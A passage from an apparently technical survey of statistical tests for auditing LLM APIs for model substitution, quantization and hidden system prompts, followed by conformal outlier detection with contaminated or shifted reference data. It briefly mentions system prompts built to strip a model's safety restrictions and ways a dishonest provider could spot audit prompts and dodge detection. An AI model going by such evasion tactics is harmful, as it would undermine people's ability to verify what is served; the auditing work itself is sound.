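They then audited 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11. Providers may reasonably run a model at 32-bit or 16-bit precision, so the null hypothesis was that the API matched one of these versions. The test rejected only if both p-values were below 1%. This is equivalent to using the larger p-value, as was done with the known sources of jailbreak prompts. Some deviations were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

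Gao and colleagues compute the p-value as B/M, with M = 1,000, and reject when it is strictly below 1%, so B must be 9 or less. Against a single reference version, that happens with probability 10/1,001, just under 1%, so the strict inequality makes up for the missing +1 correction. It no longer does when they combine three kinds of prompts and test each at the 0.33% level, because each test then rejects when B is 3 or less, which has probability 0.40%.

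### Ranking each output among fresh samples

The alternative design gives every output its own rank. Saad, Freer and colleagues (2019), in *A Family of Exact Goodness-of-Fit Tests for High-Dimensional Discrete Distributions*, worked out the exact theory for outputs that can tie, as text can. The auditor chooses a rule for ordering outputs, draws m fresh samples x₁, …, xₘ from the claimed model, and attaches a random number between 0 and 1 to each sample and to the observed output y. The rank is

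R = (number of samples below y) + (number equal to y with a smaller random number)

If the claimed model produced y, R is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to m. The random numbers make ties impossible, so the symmetry argument applies directly.

Breaking ties correctly requires drawing one random number for the observed output and using it in all its comparisons. A separate coin toss for each tie would give R the wrong distribution. Suppose the model always gives the same output and m = 10. R should then take each value from 0 to 10 with probability 1/11, or 9.1%. With separate coin tosses, R would be the number of heads in ten tosses, so it would be 5 about 25% of the time and 0 only 0.1% of the time.

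To audit an API, the tester repeats this for many outputs and applies a standard test of uniformity to the ranks. The tester doesn't need to simulate whole batches, because R has the same distribution under the null hypothesis for every model.

### When uniform ranks mean that the model is right

A correct model gives uniform ranks, but a wrong model can also give them for some values of m. Saad and colleagues prove that the two distributions are equal if and only if R is uniform for every m. If the distributions differ, R is non-uniform for all m above some threshold.

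A fixed m may be too small to show the difference. Let V be the position of the output in the claimed distribution, so that V = 0.9 means that 90% of the model's outputs fall below it. Given V, the rank is binomial with m trials and success probability V. It follows that R is uniform exactly when

average of Vᵏ = 1/(k + 1), for k = 1, …, m.

de Frutos, Olmos and colleagues (2024), in *Training Implicit Generative Models via an Invariant Statistical Loss*, use this relation for continuous data, where they train generative models by making the ranks as uniform as possible. With m = 1, it checks only that V averages one half.

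Suppose an API's outputs always fall at the 21.1st or 78.9th percentile of the claimed model's distribution, with equal probability. The two distributions are very different, but if V is the percentile written as a fraction, the averages of V, V² and V³ match those of a uniform distribution. The ranks are therefore uniform with m = 1, 2 or 3 reference samples. With m = 4, the probabilities of the five ranks are 19.4%, 22.2%, 16.7%, 22.2% and 19.4%. With m = 100, the ranks form two obvious clusters.

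The theorem also requires an ordering that separates all distinct outputs. Testers usually order outputs by a score, and different outputs can have the same score. If the claimed model answers "red" or "blue" equally often and the two have equal scores, an API that always answers "red" gives uniform ranks. Pooling ranks across prompts can also hide a mismatch. If an API's outputs rank in the lower half on some prompts and in the upper half on an equal number of others, the combined ranks can be uniform even though they are not uniform on any single prompt.

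The test's power depends largely on the ordering. In one example, Saad and colleagues tested whether strings of 16 zeros and ones were completely random, when each actually had an odd number of ones. Dictionary order was almost useless because such strings are spread evenly through it. Sorting the strings by whether they had an odd or even number of ones worked best. They prove that, for any difference, some ordering reveals it even with m = 1, but constructing that ordering requires knowing the distribution of the outputs, which the tester doesn't know.

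### Reading the histogram of ranks

A histogram of the ranks can show the kind of misfit. Suppose the claimed model's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table shows where outputs from other normal distributions would rank when m is large.

| Distribution of the API's scores | Lowest tenth of ranks | Middle fifth | Highest tenth | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
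| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 10% | 20% | 10% | Flat |
| Mean 0.5, standard deviation 1 | 3.7% | 17.7% | 21.7% | Sloped |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 2 | 26.1% | 10.1% | 26.1% | U-shaped |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.5% | 38.8% | 0.5% | Humped |

A slope means the API's outputs tend to score higher or lower than the model's. A U shape means they are more spread out, and a hump means they cluster near the middle. Saad and colleagues found a hump when they compared two ways of dividing 20 items into groups. Summary statistics such as the average number of groups looked normal, but the test outputs were too often near the centre of the reference samples.

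These readings are less certain when the histogram combines many prompts. Scores that are too high on half the prompts and too low on the others also produce a U shape, even when the spread on each prompt is correct.

### The Rank-Based Uniformity Test

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies output ranking to APIs. Its test, RUT, sends 100 ordinary user prompts to the API, once each, and generates 100 responses to each prompt with a local copy of the named model. Sending each prompt once makes the audit hard to recognize. A provider that notices a prompt repeated many times could answer it with the genuine model.

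The score is the average log-rank of a response's tokens. At each position, the local model ranks all possible next tokens from most to least probable, and the score uses the logarithm of the actual token's rank. A three-token response whose tokens rank 1, 1 and 4 scores (0 + 0 + ln 4)/3 = 0.46. Less predictable responses score higher. Zhu and colleagues chose this score because it separated models from altered versions better than four alternatives, including the likelihood.

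Each API response then gets a rank r between 0 and 1 among the 100 local responses to its prompt. The Cramér–von Mises test compares the N sorted ranks with evenly spaced values:

ω² = 1/(12N) + Σᵢ ( (2i − 1)/(2N) − r₍ᵢ₎ )²

For uniform ranks, ω² averages 1/6, and a 5% test rejects uniformity when ω² is above about 0.46. Comparing ranks of 0.35, 0.52, 0.68, 0.81 and 0.94 with the evenly spaced values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 gives an ω² of 0.17, so five ranks this high are unremarkable. A hundred ranks with the same typical gap from their evenly spaced values would give an ω² of about 3, which is very strong evidence that the ranks are not uniform.

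Zhu and colleagues tested providers that send only some requests to a substitute. They measured power at every substitution rate from 0 to 100% and took the area under the curve, the power AUC. A test that rejected 5% of the time regardless of the substitute would score 0.05. They compared RUT with an MMD test that used ten responses to each of ten prompts, and with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test that pools the log-rank scores from all prompts.

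| Substitute | RUT | MMD | KS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.017 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.474 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 | 0.005 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.330 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.006 |

RUT did best on all three 4-bit models, but 8-bit versions mostly went undetected. On coding prompts, though, RUT's figure for 4-bit Gemma fell to 0.136, below MMD's 0.170.

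Hidden system prompts, instructions that the provider adds to every request, were much easier to detect. With three prompts designed to remove a model's safety restrictions, RUT scored between 0.858 and 0.895 and MMD between 0.753 and 0.816. A test that always detected substitution rates above 11% and never detected lower ones would score 0.89.

The KS test's weakness probably comes from pooling scores across prompts. Some prompts lead to higher scores than others whichever model answers them. Both pools cover the same prompts, so they resemble each other more closely than two independent samples would, which makes the test very conservative. It rejected an identical model in at most 0.4% of trials. Ranking within each prompt avoids this problem.

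### A missing space and other live results

Zhu and colleagues also tested live providers. They compared each model running on an A6000 graphics card with the same model on an A100 and with commercial APIs. The table gives the share of trials in which each test rejected at the 5% level.

| Model and source | RUT | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, local A100 | 9.4% | 14.2% |
| Llama, Nebius | 96.2% | 94.4% |
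| Llama, Novita | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Mistral, local A100 | 5.8% | 13.8% |
| Mistral, Hugging Face | 18.8% | 100% |
| Gemma, local A100 | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| Gemma, Nebius | 31.2% | 43.2% |

The two tests mostly agreed, except on Mistral served by Hugging Face. That API left out the space at the start of each response. MMD compares responses position by position, so one missing character shifted everything after it. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, MMD's rejection rate fell from 100% to 21.1%.

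The audit counts a deviation as significant only if a test rejects in more than half of the trials, so Gemma on Nebius passes. That cutoff is lenient, because Gemma's 31% rejection rate on Nebius is about five times the rate for the local A100, which suggests a real difference that a test with 100 prompts often misses.

### Dividing by m instead of m + 1

RUT's formula for the rank lacks the +1 correction. If a local responses score lower than the API's response and b score the same, the formula is

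r = (a + Ub)/m

where U is a random number between 0 and 1. When nothing ties, b is zero and U has no effect. The rank is then a/m, which takes one of m + 1 equally spaced values from 0 to 1. Its variance under the null hypothesis is

(m + 2)/(12m) = (1/12) × (1 + 2/m),

which is 1 + 2/m times the variance of a uniform number. The excess is 2% for m = 100 but 20% for m = 10. With m = 1, every rank is 0 or 1 and the variance is three times too large.

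The corrected version is

r = (a + U(b + 1)) / (m + 1).

The statistic r is one minus the randomized p-value derived earlier, with 1 − U in place of U, so it is exactly uniform with or without ties.

The effect on the test also depends on the number of prompts. If there are no ties, the uncorrected formula raises the average of ω² under the null hypothesis from 1/6 to

(1/6) × [ (m + 2)/(m + 1) + N/(m(m + 1)) ].

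For RUT's settings, m = 100 and N = 100, the average rises by 2%, and a large-sample approximation puts the false alarm rate of the 5% test at about 5.2%. With 1,000 prompts, the rate is about 5.7%. If an auditor generated only ten local responses for each of 100 prompts to save computing time, the average would double and the false alarm rate would be about 17%. The error grows with N because the ranks are not uniform, and the test detects this more easily with more prompts. The corrected formula needs no extra computation and removes the problem for any m.

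Zhu and colleagues state that RUT's false alarm rate equals the chosen level. This would be true if they knew the model's exact score distribution, but 100 samples only approximate it. The missing correction still explains very little of the rejection rates of 5.8%, 6.0% and 9.4% for identical models on different cards. In 500 independent trials, chance alone would move the rate by about one percentage point in either direction, so the rates for Mistral and Gemma are consistent with 5.2%, but Llama's 9.4% is not.

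Different cards can add numbers in a different order, which changes rounding and slightly alters a model's probabilities. In that case the null hypothesis is false, and the test correctly detects a difference that no customer would care about. Alternatively, the trials may have shared prompts or responses, letting one unusual collection affect many of them. MMD's rates on the same comparisons were further above 5%, so the results do not favour it over RUT.

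### Fresh samples or a stored reference set

RUT generates new reference responses for every prompt, 10,000 in all. This makes the ranks independent when the API serves the model it names, as the Cramér–von Mises test requires. If an auditor instead sent one prompt 100 times and ranked all the answers among the same 100 reference responses, the ranks would be dependent, just as sharing a reference set makes the p-values dependent in Fisher's method. The test would then have a false alarm rate of about 22% instead of the intended 5%.

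A stored reference set is safe if the test allows for its sampling error. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask each API five simple multiple-choice questions, such as picking a number or a colour, because models differ in how often they give each answer. They store 1,000 answers to each question from the official provider. An audit collects 50 answers to each question from the suspect API and compares the two sets of counts with a chi-squared test, which accounts for sampling error in both.

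They combine the five p-values with the Cauchy combination test:

T = average of tan( π(½ − p) ), combined p-value = ½ − arctan(T)/π

A small p-value makes the tangent very large, so one revealing question can decide the result. The combined p-value is approximate, as are the chi-squared p-values, especially when some answers are rare. To get an exact p-value for a question, an auditor could shuffle the pooled answers between the two sources and apply the +1 formula.

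An audit of 250 requests costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. Miao and colleagues made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time for the four models in their cost analysis when the API used either the named model or a substitute for every request. Unlike RUT, which needs the weights, their method also works for models whose weights are secret, provided there is a trusted official API. However, a dishonest provider could easily notice the same question being asked 50 times and send those requests to the genuine model. An unlucky set of stored answers also affects every audit of that model, though with 1,000 answers the effect should be small.

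Some questions are much better than others at exposing a substituted model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit of a small model served at 4 bits instead of 16. On a question with many plausible answers, the test flagged 42% of the 4-bit version's responses, so about 72 queries would be enough to catch a provider that used it for 10% of requests. On a question with a predictable answer, the test flagged only 6%, barely above its false alarm rate of about 5%.

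### Honest providers with different settings

Rejecting the null hypothesis does not prove that a provider swapped the model, because the provider's settings also change the distribution of outputs. These settings include the temperature, which controls how random the output is, penalties for repeating words, and default system prompts. Providers rarely document them.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, therefore test a broader null hypothesis, that the API serves the named model under some legitimate configuration. They score each response by comparing its surprisal with what the named model would expect:

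z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the negative log-probability of the token at position t, and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of that quantity under the model. The test resembles the typicality test for images, but it detects only responses that are too surprising. The method adjusts the temperature until the whole batch's scores are centred on zero, which corrects for most legitimate differences in settings, and then counts the responses with z above 3.

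Mei and colleagues set the threshold for this count by simulating whole batches. For each of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, they simulate 2,000 honest audits and find the 95th percentile of the count. The threshold is the largest of these percentiles, so no configuration in the pool has a false alarm rate above 5%, apart from simulation error.

Mei and colleagues tried the method on 26 honest endpoints serving two open models. With 200 requests, its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on every endpoint. Its power to detect a provider that substituted another model for 10% of requests ranged from 33% to 100% across the four main tests. They also reran MMD and RUT, using the corrected rank formula for RUT. With thresholds high enough to pass the same legitimate configurations, neither test detected any 10% substitution. RUT is sensitive to changes in temperature, so a threshold high enough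 to allow for them also lets a small share of substituted responses pass.

The result depends on which configurations the auditor considers legitimate. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties out of the pool, the method flagged one developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits. The method also rarely detected one substitute, the previous release of the same model served from its developer's platform. Power never exceeded 7% when that release replaced up to a quarter of long responses.

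A pass also applies only to the prompts in the audit. Zhang and colleagues applied the MMD test to the three resellers, using two sets of exam questions and two sets of harmful requests. The test rejected in 40 of 66 comparisons, whereas endpoints serving the models they named would produce about three rejections at the 5% level. In a controlled check with known models, it missed 18.7% of substitutions. Gemini-2.5-flash passed at all three resellers on competition mathematics problems, although the same endpoints scored about 47 points below the official API on the medical questions.

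## Reference data that are contaminated or out of date

Most detectors depend on reference examples that someone collected earlier and assumed to be ordinary, whereas an auditor who has a model's weights can generate fresh reference outputs at any time. The rank argument requires a new in-distribution input to be exchangeable with the collected examples. This fails if some of the examples are outliers, or if ordinary inputs have changed since the collection. Hidden outliers usually make a detector miss more outliers among new inputs, while a change in ordinary inputs can raise the false alarm rate far above the chosen level.

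### Hidden outliers in the reference set

Suppose a bank uses 999 past transactions as its reference set, and ten of them are undetected frauds. A new fraud scores higher than all 989 legitimate transactions but lower than the ten old frauds. Its p-value is (1 + 10)/1000, or 1.1%, so a 1% test does not flag it. The test cannot flag any input that scores below all ten frauds, because the p-value of such an input is at least 1.1%.

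The loss is smaller at more lenient levels. With 999 reference examples, a 5% test flags an input that ranks among the top 50. If hidden outliers occupy ten of those places, an ordinary input must rank among the top 40 of 990 ordinary scores, so the false alarm rate falls to 4.0%. In the earlier example with normal curves, power falls from 64% to about 60%. A 1% test on the same data has a power of about 37% with a clean reference set and zero with the contaminated one, if the ten outliers outscore every new input.

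Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, give a general bound. With n₀ ordinary examples and n₁ hidden outliers,

false alarm rate ≤ α − (n₁/(n₀ + 1)) × (1 − α − F),

where F is the average share of the hidden outliers that score at or below the test's threshold. Setting F = 0 gives the 4.0% above. The bound is below α whenever more than a share α of the hidden outliers score above the threshold, which is true of any detector that flags outliers more often than a 5% test should flag ordinary inputs. In a simulation by Araz and Spannowsky, 5% contamination cut the false alarm rate of a 5% test to about 0.9%.

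Contamination can raise false alarms if the hidden outliers score low. For example, a reference set of CIFAR-10 photographs might contain some images of house numbers, which a likelihood score would rank as more typical than the photographs. With F = 1, the bound becomes α(n + 1)/(n₀ + 1), where n = n₀ + n₁. If 50 of 999 examples are house numbers, a 5% test has a false alarm rate of up to 5.3%.

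This is the most harm that 50 hidden outliers can do, whatever their scores. Araz and Spannowsky warn that outliers in the detector's training data could also cause excess false alarms. Training on outliers might lead the detector to give them low scores, but the same limit applies as long as the training data are separate from the reference set. The greater danger is that the detector will miss such outliers.

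### Cleaning the set with fifty labels

Deleting the highest-scoring reference examples as presumed outliers raises the false alarm rate if they are ordinary. Suppose all 999 examples are ordinary and the user deletes the top ten. A 1% test with the remaining 989 flags an input if at most eight of them score higher. With the deleted ten included, up to 18 ordinary examples can score higher than a flagged input, so the false alarm rate is 1.9% instead of 1%.

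Bashari and colleagues propose Label-Trim, in which a person inspects only the m highest-scoring reference examples and removes just the outliers. The usual +1 formula then gives the p-value from the remaining examples.

The inspection slightly disturbs the symmetry between the new input and the reference examples. Whether a hidden outlier is among the m examples inspected depends on how many ordinary reference examples score higher than it, but not on the new input. Bashari and colleagues prove that this adds at most 1/(n₀ + 1) to their bound if m ≤ α(n + 1). For 50 inspected examples and a 1% test, that condition requires at least 4,999 reference examples.

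They tested the method with CIFAR-10 photographs as the ordinary images and six other image collections as sources of outliers. The detector's training data contained the same share of outliers as the reference set. The table gives the false alarm rate of a 1% test, followed by its power relative to the untreated reference set.

| Reference set | 1% contamination | 3% contamination | 5% contamination |
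|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.8%, 1.00 | 0.5%, 1.00 | 0.4%, 1.00 |
| All outliers removed | 1.0%, 1.17 | 1.0%, 1.55 | 0.9%, 1.96 |
| Top scores deleted unseen | 1.7%, 1.66 | 2.7%, 2.79 | 3.6%, 4.16 |
| Label-Trim, 50 labels | 1.0%, 1.17 | 1.0%, 1.52 | 0.8%, 1.79 |
| Up to 50 clean examples only | 0%, 0 | 0%, 0 | 0%, 0 |

Fifty labels were enough to recover nearly all the power lost at 1% and 3% contamination, and most of it at 5%. Deleting the top scores without checking them appeared to give the most power, but only because the test's false positive rate was up to 3.6 times its stated level.

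The untreated set did better than the bank in the example, where the 1% test flagged nothing. Under the bound, a fall from 1% to 0.8% means roughly a fifth of the hidden outliers scored above the threshold. The others did little harm because the detector could not tell them from ordinary images.

For the last row, the same 50 labels were used on randomly chosen examples, and only the ordinary ones were kept. With at most 50 examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2%, so a test at the 1% level can never raise an alarm. At the 3% level the test did raise alarms, but with 1% contamination it had only 71% of the power it had with the untreated set. A large reference set with a few outliers can therefore be more useful than a small clean one.

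### When ordinary inputs change

Suppose ordinary scores followed a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 when the user collected a large reference set. A 5% test flags scores above 1.645. If a new camera then raises the scores of ordinary images by 0.5, the test flags 12.6% of them, because that is the probability that a standard normal value exceeds 1.145.

The relative error is larger for stricter tests. The same shift raises a 1% false alarm rate to 3.4% and a 0.1% rate to 0.48%. If ordinary scores fell by half a standard deviation instead, the 5% test's false alarm rate would drop to 1.6%. The test would also miss more outliers if their scores fell too.

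Hidden outliers and a shift can mask each other's effect on the false alarm rate. If 30 of 999 reference examples are high-scoring outliers, only 20 of the top 50 scores come from ordinary inputs, and the false alarm rate is about 2.1%. The half-unit shift raises the rate back to about 6%. Someone who checked only this rate would see nothing seriously wrong, and removing the outliers would double the number of false alarms.

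Enlarging an outdated reference set only makes the estimate of the wrong threshold more precise. Araz and Spannowsky found this in the LHC Olympics data, a public set of simulated particle collisions. A new particle would show up as an excess of events near one mass. They searched between 3.3 and 3.7 TeV (a unit physicists use for mass and energy) and used events at other masses as the reference set, since few of those should contain the particle.

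The classifier scored events by four properties of the particle jets, without using the mass. But those properties vary with mass, so ordinary events in the window scored slightly higher than the reference events, with an average of 0.292 compared with 0.283. This raised the false alarm rate of a 5% test to 8.7%. The rate stayed there as the reference set grew from 100 to 380,000 events.

The window contained about 62,000 events, of which 0.6% came from the simulated new particle. The number of flagged events was about 46 standard deviations above expectation. Physicists normally require five to claim a discovery, but nearly all of this excess came from the mismatch between the window and the reference events.

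### The weighted p-value

If the user knows how conditions have changed, the test can give more weight to reference examples that resemble present inputs. Let P be the distribution of the reference examples and Q the distribution of ordinary inputs now. The weight w(x) is the density of x under Q divided by its density under P, so an example that is now twice as common gets a weight of 2. For a new input x with score s(x), the weighted p-value is

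p_w(x) = ( w(x) + sum of w(xᵢ) over reference examples with sᵢ ≥ s(x) ) / ( w(x) + sum of all w(xᵢ) )

With equal weights, this is the +1 formula. The new input's own weight replaces the added ones.

The proof changes one step of the original symmetry argument. Suppose the n + 1 inputs are known, but not which one is new. If input i is new, it came from Q and the others came from P, so the joint density is w(xᵢ) times the product of all n + 1 densities under P. That product is the same whichever input is new, so input i is the new one with probability proportional to w(xᵢ). The false alarm rate is then at most α by Harrison's weighted counting inequality.

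Suppose a security camera's reference set has 90 daytime photographs and 9 taken at night, matching a time when 10% of pictures came from the night. Now half do. Daytime pictures get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 5/9, and night pictures get 0.5/0.1, or 5. Three night photographs and no daytime ones outscore a new night picture. The ordinary p-value is 4/100, so a 5% test flags it. The weighted p-value is

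(5 + 3 × 5) / (5 + 90 × 5/9 + 9 × 5) = 20/100 = 0.20.

The picture is unusual among the old photographs mainly because it was taken at night.

The smallest attainable p-value now depends on the input. It is 5/100 for a night picture, five times the ordinary minimum, and about 0.006 for a daytime picture. A common measure of the loss of information is the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 36 for a set of 99 photographs.

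Weighting cannot supply examples that are missing altogether. If the camera had never taken a night picture, we could not use weights to learn how ordinary night pictures score. A hospital that has only adult scans has the same problem when it starts to treat children.

### Estimating the weights

The guarantee assumes the exact weights, which users seldom know. Users commonly estimate them by training a classifier to distinguish current inputs from reference examples. The estimate of w is the classifier's odds that an input is current, adjusted for the sizes of the two collections. Araz and Spannowsky recommend fitting this classifier on data separate from the scores used in the test.

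Moderate random errors in the weights may do little harm. In a simulation where the exact weights were known, each was multiplied by random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, and the false alarm rate stayed close to 5%. Errors that consistently favour high or low scores would not average out.

On the collision data, they trained the classifier to separate events in the window from the reference events using only their anomaly scores. Weighting lowered the false alarm rate from 8.7% to 5.0% and the excess from 46 standard deviations to 0.2. They also searched five mass windows in turn, retraining the detector for each. The unweighted test gave excesses of about five standard deviations or more even in windows with almost no signal, while the weighted test never gave more than two.

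Weighting also raised the smallest attainable p-value by a factor of about 2.4, because it gave the highest-scoring events the largest weights. A user would need about 2.4 times as many reference events to restore the original minimum. Weighting made events from the new particle harder to flag, too. Their median p-value rose from 0.049 to 0.087 when they made up 1% of the window, and from 0.048 to 0.105 when they made up 5%.

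Part of this loss comes from estimating the weights on data that contain the signal. The new particle's events score high, so the classifier learns that high scores are common in the window, and the weights correct for this as if ordinary events had changed. This removes part of the signal. The false alarm rate stayed at or below 5% even when 20% of the window was signal, but the weighted test found nothing where a perfect estimate of the background would have given an excess of about three standard deviations. The detector was deliberately weak, so a better one might have kept some of the signal.

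This difficulty is more severe for an OOD detector, because the classifier may identify an input unlike anything in the reference set as a typical example of the new conditions and give it a very large weight. In the camera example, the reference weights add up to 95, so a new picture with an estimated weight of 95 would have a p-value of at least 0.5, however high its score. Computing the weights from only a few features that are expected to change, such as the time of day, reduces this risk.

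### Batches of weighted p-values

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) controls the false discovery rate (FDR) for ordinary rank p-values because they depend on one another in a particular positive way. Hennhöfer and Preisach report that Ying Jin and Emmanuel Candès showed that weighted p-values need not have this property. It can fail when a reference example has a large weight, which raises the p-values of inputs that score below the example but lowers those of inputs that score above it, because for them the weight appears only in the denominator.

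Jin and Candès therefore developed weighted conformalized selection as a replacement. For each input j, it computes a separate set of auxiliary p-values and uses them to find a rank Rⱼ. Input j remains a candidate if its weighted p-value is at most αRⱼ/m, where m is the batch size. A pruning step, usually randomized, then removes some candidates. With exact weights and independent inputs, the procedure keeps the FDR at or below α. BH still controls the FDR in large samples if the weights are bounded and some further conditions hold.

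The guarantee is weaker when the weights are estimated. If they are estimated from separate data and are never off by more than a factor of γ, the FDR in a large batch is at most about αγ², where α is the target FDR. For a 10% target, this bound is 14.4% when γ is 1.2 and 40% when γ is 2.

Hennhöfer and Preisach measured the loss of power in simulations with exact weights, batches of 1,000 inputs, 50 anomalies and a target FDR of 10%. The old and new distributions of ordinary inputs overlapped by half. With 1,000 reference examples, the weighted procedure had a power of 23.2%, compared with 55.9% for a reference set drawn from current conditions. With 5,000 examples, the figures were 45.4% and 61.0%. Adding old data made up much of the difference, but 1,000 current examples still gave more power than 5,000 old ones.

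In another version, the inputs shifted only in a feature that had no effect on the score. The unweighted p-values were still valid, but weighting by that feature cut power to 16.8%. A change in the inputs alone therefore does not justify weighting. It is better to check first whether the scores of in-distribution inputs have changed, for example by testing whether fresh ones have uniform p-values.

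Tests on real data support the same conclusion. Across 24 combinations of dataset and detector with a mild shift and 2,000 reference examples, median power was 9.9% for ordinary BH, 8.1% with exact weights and 5.2% with estimated weights. Ordinary BH rarely exceeded its FDR target clearly. But under a stronger shift with 1,000 reference examples, its median FDR was about 25% against a target of 10%, and it clearly exceeded the target in 15 of the 24 combinations.

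### Ranking within groups

If only the frequency of each group changes, the user can avoid weights by ranking each input among reference examples from its own group. The +1 formula and the usual argument then apply within each group, so the false alarm rate is at most α in every group, whatever the mix becomes. The user must define the groups before seeing the scores. This method, known as Mondrian conformal prediction, also exposes errors that cancel out in a pooled test. Araz and Spannowsky simulated six groups whose ordinary scores rose from one to the next. The pooled p-values looked valid overall, but their average was 0.66 in the lowest group and 0.33 in the highest, where 0.5 would be correct. Ranking within groups brought all six averages to 0.5.

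However, each group needs enough reference examples of its own. The security camera has only nine photographs from the night, so no night picture can get a p-value below 0.1. The picture that three of them outscore gets 4/10, or 0.40, while the weighted formula, which also uses the daytime photographs, gives it 0.20.

Mendiratta, Weitz and Duarte (2026), in *Localized anomaly detection with a calorimeter normalizing flow*, had enough reference data to split it into groups and still test at the strict level of 0.1%. A calorimeter measures a particle's energy from the shower of secondary particles it sets off. They looked for a hypothetical particle that decays into two photons, using simulated showers from single photons as the reference set. Showers vary with energy, so they divided 30,000 reference photons into five energy bins of about 6,000 and ranked each new shower within its bin.

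Because the p-values can take only evenly spaced values, the test's expected false alarm rate was between 0.083% and 0.1%, depending on the exact size of the bin. Over 40 random divisions of the photons into reference and test sets, the measured rate averaged 0.09%, with a standard deviation of 0.025 percentage points. A threshold from the theoretical score distribution gave six times the intended number of false alarms, because the generative model behind the score was inaccurate in the tail.

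The score was the largest of 14 standardized sums, each covering a different region of the detector. As in *iDECODe*, ranking one combined score avoids merging p-values. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, this score detected more than 95% of showers from the heaviest simulated particle when it decayed at or just behind the front of the calorimeter, while the model's overall likelihood detected less than 5%.

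Energy bins protect only against changes in energy. All the simulated photons entered the calorimeter at the same point. When Mendiratta and colleagues moved ordinary photon showers 80 millimetres sideways, the test flagged more than 99.9% of them. A real detector would need reference showers for other positions and a model that takes position into account.

### Groups with only a handful of examples

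In factory inspection, each product is a group, and a new product may come with only k reference images. The p-value is then a multiple of 1/(k + 1), so it cannot go below 0.20 with four images or 0.111 with eight. Thai and Nguyen (2026) point out in *How Many Categories Are Enough?* that a 5% or 10% test on so few images can never raise an alarm, which is the only reason it has no false alarms.

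Another test used the 20% level, the lowest that four reference images can support. The reference images were clean, but the new images had added noise or other changes. On MVTec, a collection of 15 products, noise raised the false alarm rate to 34.1%, and JPEG compression raised it to 33.6%. On VisA, a collection of 12 products, the rate stayed between 13.3% and 14.6% for every type of change, so the effect of a change can depend on the collection.

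On MVTec, the rate was already 21.2% with clean images, so the noise does not explain the whole excess. Because they had so few images, Thai and Nguyen used leave-one-out reference scores, which lack the exact guarantee even without a shift.

Borrowing images of other products gives a finer grid of possible p-values, but those images show how ordinary scores vary for other products. The user needs many different products to support a claim about a new one, just as frames from a few videos are weak evidence about a new video. Suppose a fifth of all products always cause false alarms and the rest never do. A random sample of 13 products would contain none of the bad ones 5.5% of the time, so 13 products without a false alarm are not enough to establish with 95% confidence that the average false-alarm rate is at most 20%. That takes at least 14 products, and the minimum is 29 for a 10% rate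 and 59 for a 5% rate.

After using some products to set up the test, Thai and Nguyen had only three or four left for this check, so no threshold ever passed it. When they pooled the other products without a guarantee, a test at the 20% level had an average false alarm rate of 24.2% within MVTec and 9.9% when MVTec products served as the reference for VisA.
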